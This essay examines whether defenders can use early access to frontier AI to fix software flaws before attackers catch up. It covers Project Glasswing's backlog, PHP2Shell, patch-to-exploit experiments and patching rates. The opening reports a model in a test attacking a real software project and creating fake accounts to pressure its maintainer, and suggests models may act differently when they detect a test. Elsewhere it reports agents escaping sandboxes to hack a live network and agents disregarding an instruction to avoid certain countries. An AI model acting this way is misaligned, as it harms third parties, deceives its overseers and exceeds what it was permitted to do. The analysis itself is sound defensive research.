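In July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skill with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, reported that no harm resulted. AISI then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's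 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so they may behave differently outside one.

There was another case by July. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. That organisation was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so the break-in probably didn't require a model as capable as Astra. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and hacking other systems.

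These attacks didn't require anyone to steal or publish weights. Mythos 5 had been out for less than eight weeks when it attacked the software project, and most software maintainers couldn't use it to defend themselves.

The cases are weaker evidence about fully rogue agents. AISI had set Mythos 5 a hacking task, and one attack on the wrong target is much less than a months-long campaign against people trying to stop it. There are also too few incidents to estimate how soon after a model's arrival an attack is likely. But nothing in this record supports a plan that assumes some months will pass between a model's first use and its first unwanted attack.

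### A six-week delay

If new models arrive faster than defences, developers could slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they must, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes principles for a law and announces steps that Anthropic is taking on its own.

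Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

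The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, reached a very different figure. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect, but only slightly.

The gap between 42 days and two or three days exists mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas on a smaller scale and use what they learn in the run that starts in January. The next model will come out later, but it should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. The company's permanent loss is mostly the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

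Both figures can be right, because Amodei's six weeks refer to one training run, while Lifland's two to three days refer to a dangerous level of capability that may lie several models ahead. A defender who worries about Anthropic's next model gains up to six weeks with the current one, provided that no other company reaches that model's level first. That condition is doubtful, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks before the announcement.

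The modelled estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay, not what Anthropic does with the time. If the company makes its weights harder to steal and its next model less likely to turn on people, it reduces the chance that defenders will need a head start against that model. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

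### A waiting period before models improve models

Amodei's other step targets the use of AI to build better AI. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of later ones. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it.

In the AI Futures model, this wait slows AI progress more than the pretraining delay does. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies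 to every small improvement in a model.

In both cases, the wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice that. Unlike the delay from a single late training run, this delay builds up because researchers always work with a somewhat outdated model, which itself came from research done with an outdated model.

The waiting period would also help defenders more than a general pause would. As Amodei describes it, the rule bars work only on the capabilities of future frontier models, so defenders could use the new model to look for vulnerabilities during the wait. This helps against the model's successor, but not if the new model is itself the rogue agent, because it is already running.

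Lifland welcomes these steps but thinks they fall far short. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he expects the necessary slowdown to last many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project had already called in July for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

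In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the steps. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz finds the practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the strategy speeds up the field for too little gain in safety.

The dispute depends mostly on how much work remains. If Anthropic can fix its main security and alignment problems in a few months, a six-week delay covers a sizeable part of that time. If the work takes a decade, even the 90-day waiting period adds very little.

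### AI that speeds up its own successors

Automated AI research could shorten the intervals further. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, day and night. The loop may run more slowly than this suggests, because experiments need computing power, which more researchers can't replace, and companies need time to fit AI into their work.

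A simple calculation gives an idea of the limits. Suppose a new frontier level takes 2.5 months of research, and AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast. The interval becomes

2.5 × (1 − a + a/k) months.

If AI speeds up half the work tenfold, the interval falls to about 1.4 months. Even if that half took no time, the other half would still take 1.25 months. The interval can shrink to days only if AI speeds up nearly everything, including the experiments.

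There is evidence that this is still some way off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the forecasts give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own office.

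These findings are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a whole research programme, but they are less reassuring about hacking. Office and research work is messy, and its results are often hard to judge, whereas an agent attacking a network can see at once whether it has got in. AI could therefore speed up gains in hacking skill well before it can replace a researcher.

Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about which abilities arrive first. Automated research might produce defensive tools first, such as better forecasts of when and how malicious people will attack. But safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Automation would then speed up the development of offensive abilities more than that of the safeguards against them.

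Institutions may not speed up at all. Chan and colleagues note that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, though rapid progress might also push governments to act. The hospitals' defences in the opening example take fourteen months. If a new frontier level arrived every 2.5 months, five or six would arrive before the work was done. If one arrived every 1.4 months, there would be ten, and the finished defences would have to hold against a model ten levels above the one that helped plan them.

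## Project Glasswing: finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the closest thing so far to a real trial of a defensive head start. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years", while frontier AI would probably advance substantially within months.

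### Who had access, and when

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or in a stronger form. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain widely used software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for running Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Far more of the support therefore went to running the model than to the people who would have to deal with its findings.

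On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Even one that met them on 2 June had only 2.9 months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, compared with 4.7 months for the first partners. The programme now included about 200 organisations, while Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

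In August, Anthropic tried to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to Mythos 5. It let customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, run the scan on the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, so a service that returns only patches or alerts is much safer. This could greatly widen access at little risk, but it began on 21 August, a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

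On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for the level that fits their work. The Glasswing partners moved into one of these levels. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than five weeks.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many maintainers of such projects are volunteers. The open-source scan is the part of Glasswing that outsiders can measure, because the partners mostly fix their own software without publishing counts.

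A finding starts as a candidate, which is a crash or suspected flaw that the model reports. One of six outside security firms then reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The software's maintainers receive the report privately, acknowledge it and, if they agree, write and release a patch. By convention, they have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers ask for everything at once, and Anthropic sends them findings that no outside firm has checked.

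One of the flaws found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

Most findings are still at an earlier stage. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds the intermediate steps. The later figures come from the dashboard as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

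| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Part of these reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The first bottleneck is human review. By November the firms had checked 17 percent of the candidates. They were checking about 27 a day, while the models added about 91. At that pace, checking the remaining 31,590 would take 3.2 years, even if the models found nothing more.

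Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says that it and its partners also lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

The 94 percent confirmation rate may not hold for all the candidates. The software security company Echo thinks it unlikely that the firms reviewed a random sample in May, according to Help Net Security. If they started with the most promising candidates, a smaller share of the rest will be real.

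### Almost four years at the present rate

The dashboard makes it possible to estimate a buildout time for this defence. Between 22 May and 2 November, which is 164 days, the number of patches rose by 532:

532 / 164 ≈ 3.2 patches a day.

On 2 November there were 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had not patched. At that rate they would take

4,458 / 3.24 ≈ 1,375 days,

or about 3.8 years. To clear them within a head start of 4.7 months, maintainers would have to release about 31 patches a day, nearly ten times as many.

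The estimate assumes that no more reports arrive. But the number of reports grew by about 21 a day over the same period, and the backlog nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If both rates continued, maintainers would never catch up.

Other features of the data make 3.8 years look too long, or simply unreliable:

- The models changed. The May figures cover Mythos Preview, while the November ones include findings from later models.
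- Patches come after reports, and many of the reports were recent in November. Patching may also be getting faster. Maintainers had released 421 patches by early September, which works out at roughly three a day until then and nearly four a day afterwards.
- Some reports will never lead to a patch, because the flaw was already known or the maintainer doesn't consider it worth fixing. In November Anthropic also stopped counting reports that repeated its own earlier findings, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable.
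- Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and it doesn't count the partners' private fixes at all.

In May, Anthropic had good reason to say it was too early to judge. It noted in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that most of the 90-day periods were still running. Those periods have since ended for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may be duplicates, but probably not most.

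The progress report also gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. This is consistent with the estimate of 3.8 years because, six weeks after the launch, the average could include only flaws already fixed, which were quick to fix.

The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that severely. Mythos Preview rated one flaw in Temporal Server, a program for coordinating other software, as critical. The program's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. A model that sees only the source code often can't tell how people run the program.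 Maintainers can remove much of the danger long before they clear the backlog if they fix the worst flaws first, but they need reliable ratings to know which flaws those are.

### VulnCheck's harsher count

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, and has followed the programme since April. In his 9 November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), he calls the result "a staggering failure". He counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, with only 15 of the fixes made since September. He also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or about 0.5 percent of the year's entries. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442.

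The 217 is a narrower count than Anthropic's 629. It covers only findings marked "fixed" in a public ledger where Anthropic lists them one by one. The 629, from Anthropic's dashboard, covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, shows that Garrity's use of the lower one makes the record look worse. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and he suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly.

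His reading of the duplicates is also doubtful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. He took the rise from two duplicates in September to about 1,650 in November as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. His worry is better supported by the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched by September before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find the same flaws during the wait, attackers can too.

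The fact that only two of the flaws were exploited proves little either way. Garrity uses the low number to question whether the findings are useful to attackers, but the number would also be low if Glasswing were succeeding, because its purpose is to fix flaws before anyone attacks them.

His complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger, and KIberblick agrees with it. KIberblick's publisher runs its own, much smaller AI search for flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. Maintainers had fixed only 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Both sent about eight findings per project, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference. KIberblick credits its publisher's practice of checking every finding and attaching evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. KIberblick has an interest in saying so, and the maintainers its publisher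 contacted may have had more time to spare.

### What maintainers found

Maintainers were short of time before Glasswing began. In March, volunteers told Axios that autonomous agents were flooding their inboxes with vague or mistaken reports (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers have to spend time reading each of these reports to find out that it is wrong. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

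The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of servers, phones and cars. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the rate of security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. In May his team examined five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. SecurityWeek reported that Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools.

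Five findings are too few to judge a model by, and curl is one of hundreds of projects that received reports. Curl also still had real flaws. In October the team moved a release forward by a few weeks after someone reported a significant flaw, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would also fix 21 others. A project with an active team can release a patch quickly when a flaw is serious enough.

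### Skipping human review

On 8 October Anthropic tried to get around its first bottleneck by launching OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free and sends the model's reports straight to the maintainers without a human checking them first (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects have to apply, and according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The 90-day deadline does not apply to unchecked findings.

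*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early trial in which professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, found that 11 were real but already known or repeated, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose cryptography library secures much of the internet's traffic, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports with a working exploit, since an engineer can verify them at once.

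The curl team had a different experience. On 5 November it received 45 reports in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described, so a project that applied such patches automatically would have become less secure.

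Two differences help reconcile the results. The trial covered only findings rated high or critical, whereas the scanner rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low and the other as medium. Curl had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, and the team still had 11 of the bugs to fix when he wrote. He is thinking about leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

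Anthropic's own counts show another drawback of skipping review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225. At least a third of the unchecked reports were therefore probably repeats or mistakes, and maintainers may have spent time on many of them.

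Skipping review gets findings out faster, but maintainers then have to do the checking that six paid firms would otherwise do. A team like OpenSSL's can handle that, but for a project with two volunteers it adds to the backlog at what was already the slowest step.

### Partners who fix their own code

The strongest evidence that the head start helped comes from the browser Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of the April fixes, all in version 150, to bugs that Mythos Preview found. Mozilla rated 180 of these bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One of the bugs it fixed in this work was 20 years old.

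Mozilla released these fixes about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, partly because it didn't wait for the restricted model. After Anthropic sent it a first set of bugs in February, Mozilla built a system in which Claude Opus 4.6, then the best public model, proposed a flaw in a particular file and wrote a test to prove it. The system also had to remove duplicates, assign bugs to engineers and track the fixes. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla could replace the older model with it.

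People still had to fix the bugs once they were found. More than 100 contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Bobby Holley, quoted in *Hardening Firefox With Mythos* (2026), wrote that the team had been working around the clock since February and that "defenders finally have a chance to win".

An attacker usually has to combine several Firefox flaws to take over a computer, because the browser confines web pages to a restricted process. The 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found therefore shouldn't be counted as 271 ways to do so. Mozilla also doesn't normally test whether a bug is exploitable. It assumes that any serious memory error could be, and uses the time saved to fix more of them.

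It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the restricted model. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer ran two cheaper public models on the task and found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes, for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched bugs that Mythos Preview had found. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), he criticised Mozilla for not publishing a comparison between models. But two matches out of 271 don't show that the public models would have found the rest. Mozilla had fixed 22 bugs in Firefox 148 using Opus 4.6, but it also improved its system between the two versions, so the change of model can't account for the whole increase. If public models could have done much of this work, more defenders could have started early, but attackers could have done the same.

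Other partners also reported gains, but in less detail. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Together, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, though Anthropic hasn't said how many the partners have fixed.

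Companies can patch faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. That is roughly 30 times the patch rate for the open-source flaws Anthropic reported. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, and Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part. But a company can tell its own engineers to fix a flaw today, without having to persuade a volunteer maintainer who has other work.

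The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, tried to give its volunteers some of the same advantages. Before scanning, 75 of its project committees wrote down which parts of their software mattered, what they trusted by design and what was out of scope. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less and spared maintainers many irrelevant findings. In August the foundation scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos 5 in three days. Each serious finding came with a draft patch, and the reports ranked flaws by how people use the software. The projects were still working on the fixes when the foundation published its account.

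Open-source software would probably benefit more from extra help of this kind than from extra scanning. In July Echo surveyed over 80 senior security leaders in the US, and 37 percent said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11 percent planned to invest next in more scanning. Anthropic has also moved toward supporting fixes, with a fund of $35 million in credits that is partly for projects that patch flaws or automate patching. Credits can pay for drafting patches, but maintainers still have to decide whether to accept them.

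Even Mozilla's fixes protected only the people who had installed them. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after releasing the fix, because some users are slow to update and an attacker could use those details against them.

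## Getting fixes installed on the machines people use

Releasing a patch can increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it yet, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Security researchers use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

### PHP2Shell, from report to server

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 researchers reported a flaw in PHP itself that could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password. This flaw and a second one became known as PHP2Shell. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, traces the repair in *PHP2Shell* (2026).

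The security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and another firm, Wiz, followed on 24 August. OpenAI independently found the same cause and sent further ways to attack it on 18 September. PHP's team then had to fix every supported version under an embargo, while everyone involved kept quiet.

AI has made embargoes harder to keep. Dan Lorenc heads Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of open-source software. He said that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that his own team found the same flaws that night with a frontier model. A programmer quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) said his agents found another flaw from a rough idea of what it was about.

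The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October. PHP's team brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, 71 days after the first report. Many server owners get PHP from a distributor, such as the maker of the Ubuntu operating system, which has to build the fix into its own packages. Distributors were still preparing their packages when the date changed. Chainguard published its version more than six hours early because Lorenc believed attacks had started. The PHP Foundation objected that this broke the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit.

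Lorenc was right that somebody was already trying to exploit PHP2Shell. The first attempts came on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

Server operators were responsible for the next stages. A hospital usually tests an update on a spare system first, because a bad update could disrupt its patient records, and then waits for an approved time to install it. In *PHP2Shell*, Marcussen (2026) told administrators not to wait for their next scheduled update. They also had to restart PHP, since a running program keeps using the old code, and then check that the fix was in place. The version number can be misleading in that check, because distributors often add a fix to an old version without changing its number. A fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server, for example, still reports PHP version 8.3.6,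 although the official fix is in 8.3.36 (sonic0002, 2026).

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for servers running PHP 8.1 or older. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* covers more than 316,500 sites, checked in August, that run on the publishing software WordPress and reveal their version numbers. Only 30 percent had a current PHP patch, and over 20 percent used PHP 7.4, which lost support in November 2022. The 30 percent figure is probably too low because of how distributors number their versions, but many sites were clearly behind before the emergency began.

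The outcome was better than one would expect from the timetable. The security analyst Sanabria wrote the following week that attackers had hit decoy servers, but he had seen no evidence of real breaches. He thought the public exploits didn't work, because these flaws are unusually difficult to exploit. The same delays could have done much more harm if the flaws had been easier to exploit.

### Building attacks from public fixes

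Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements so that they attract less attention. In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could use those fixes for attacks (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

In each attempt, GLM-5.3 received a Firefox release, some simple tools and only information that was public on the release day. It worked offline for up to 48 hours, with no help after its first instructions. It built working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. An attacker could have used these exploits to steal files from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of those versions, even if they didn't click on anything.

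The experiment has several limits:

- The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit.
- A similar effort against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model or better instructions.
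- Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a flaw that nobody had published. It found that flaw in every attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, even though the researchers had described it as a security exercise. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but a week is still several times longer than the model needed.

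Keeping the source code secret helps less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed using only the compiled program. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

Criminals are already automating this work. In November, Google's threat researchers reported a system on an attacker's server that turned new patches for popular web applications into exploits, then launched the attacks without human involvement (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*).

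An earlier campaign shows how little time defenders can have. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the investment firm a16z, describes an operator who directed a few hundred agents at PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The agents used a cheap open-weight model and two flaws disclosed four days earlier. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. A person started this campaign but partly lost control of the agents, which ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

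Attackers were fast before such agents existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response company. On average, the first attack on a flaw came 63 days after the patch's release in 2018, 1 day before it in 2024 and an estimated 7 days before it in 2025.

Patching can still help. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and they never exploit most flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share of newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited at 0.8 percent in 2025, up from less than 0.1 percent in 2022. Many attackers also start exploiting a flaw only after its patch is out. At least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. An organisation that patched immediately would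 have been safe from the later three.

### How long installation takes

A simple model treats patching like radioactive decay. If owners patch half of the remaining machines every H days, the share still unpatched after t days is

2^(−t/H).

To reach a coverage c, meaning the share of machines patched, takes

t = H × log₂(1 / (1 − c)) days.

With H = 30, half the machines have the patch after 30 days and three quarters have it after 60. Coverage reaches 95 percent after about 130 days and 99.9 percent after about 300, so going from 95 to 99.9 percent takes longer than reaching 95 percent.

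The WannaCry attack of 2017 fits this picture. Microsoft released a free patch for a Windows flaw in March. A month later someone leaked EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built for the flaw. WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, struck 59 days after the patch and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 30 days, about 26 percent would still have been unpatched when WannaCry struck.

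Current data depart from the curve. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company Qualys gave Verizon's annual breach report more than a billion records of how organisations dealt with those flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being closed soon.

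If a share p of machines never gets the patch, the unpatched share becomes

p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/H).

The difference is small at first and then decisive:

| Coverage | Half of the rest every 30 days | Same rate, but 9 percent never patched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 days | 35 days |
| 90 percent | 100 days | 195 days |
| 95 percent | 130 days | never |
| 99.9 percent | 299 days | never |

Organisations patch these dangerous flaws faster than the example assumes. If 9 percent of the flaws are never patched and 35 percent are still open at day 28, the halving time for the others is about 15 days, and coverage reaches 90 percent after about 100 days. But Qualys's records come from organisations that check their machines for flaws, and the rest of the world is probably slower to patch.

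Published patching times can look contradictory because they measure different things. Qualys gives a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing the case. Verizon, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), found that only 26 percent of critical vulnerabilities were "fully remediated". Both figures can be true if one forgotten machine keeps a flaw from counting as fully remediated. That machine matters more than the median to an attacker looking for any way in.

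The slowdown in 2025 came mostly from the increased workload. The number of cases in Qualys's data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median stayed at 9 days. Verizon's report suggests these data may be a first measurement of how fast patching can go when it relies on human checks and approvals. Qualys, which promotes automated patching, has an interest in that reading. Still, exploited flaws caused 31 percent of the incidents in Verizon's latest report, up from 20 percent in the previous edition. Verizon's researchers blame this more on organisations falling behind with patches than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

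These delays use up most of a head start. The first Glasswing partners had 4.7 months, or 143 days. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, a patch takes 130 days to reach 95 percent of machines, which leaves 13 days to find the flaw, write the patch and release it. PHP's team took 71 days from the first report to the release. Adding 130 days for installation gives about 200 days, or 6.6 months, for a single flaw that many people were treating as urgent.

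A patch also does more good if it comes out early in the head start. While few attackers have a model that can build an exploit from a fix, most can't quickly use what a published fix reveals. Once an open-weight model can build the exploit in a day or two, every new fix starts a race between attackers building the exploit and owners installing the fix. Two days after a fix comes out, owners who follow the 30-day curve have patched less than 5 percent of their machines.

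### Equipment that misses the patches

Hospitals often can't install an update on a scanner or an infusion pump until the manufacturer has checked that the device still works safely. An industrial controller may run a pump around the clock, so its operator has to wait for a planned shutdown to update it. Ezra and Zhang write that patching power grids, water systems and hospitals takes months or even years. They also mention attacks in autumn 2026 on supermarket refrigeration controllers, which no longer get updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months.

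Once a manufacturer stops issuing patches, the only permanent fix left is usually to replace the device, which takes far longer than patching. If a group of hospitals keeps its scanners for 12 years and replaces a twelfth of them each year, it would need 11.4 years to replace 95 percent of them. In 4.7 months, it would replace about 3 percent.

Unsupported software is common on ordinary servers too. Arakas studied six widely used programs, including PHP, running on more than 44.3 million internet-connected servers. At least 6 million of those servers were using a version that no longer gets security updates. The SANS Internet Storm Center has tracked the number of machines exposed to certain older flaws. It found that the occasional sharp falls came from owners retiring outdated systems, never from patching.

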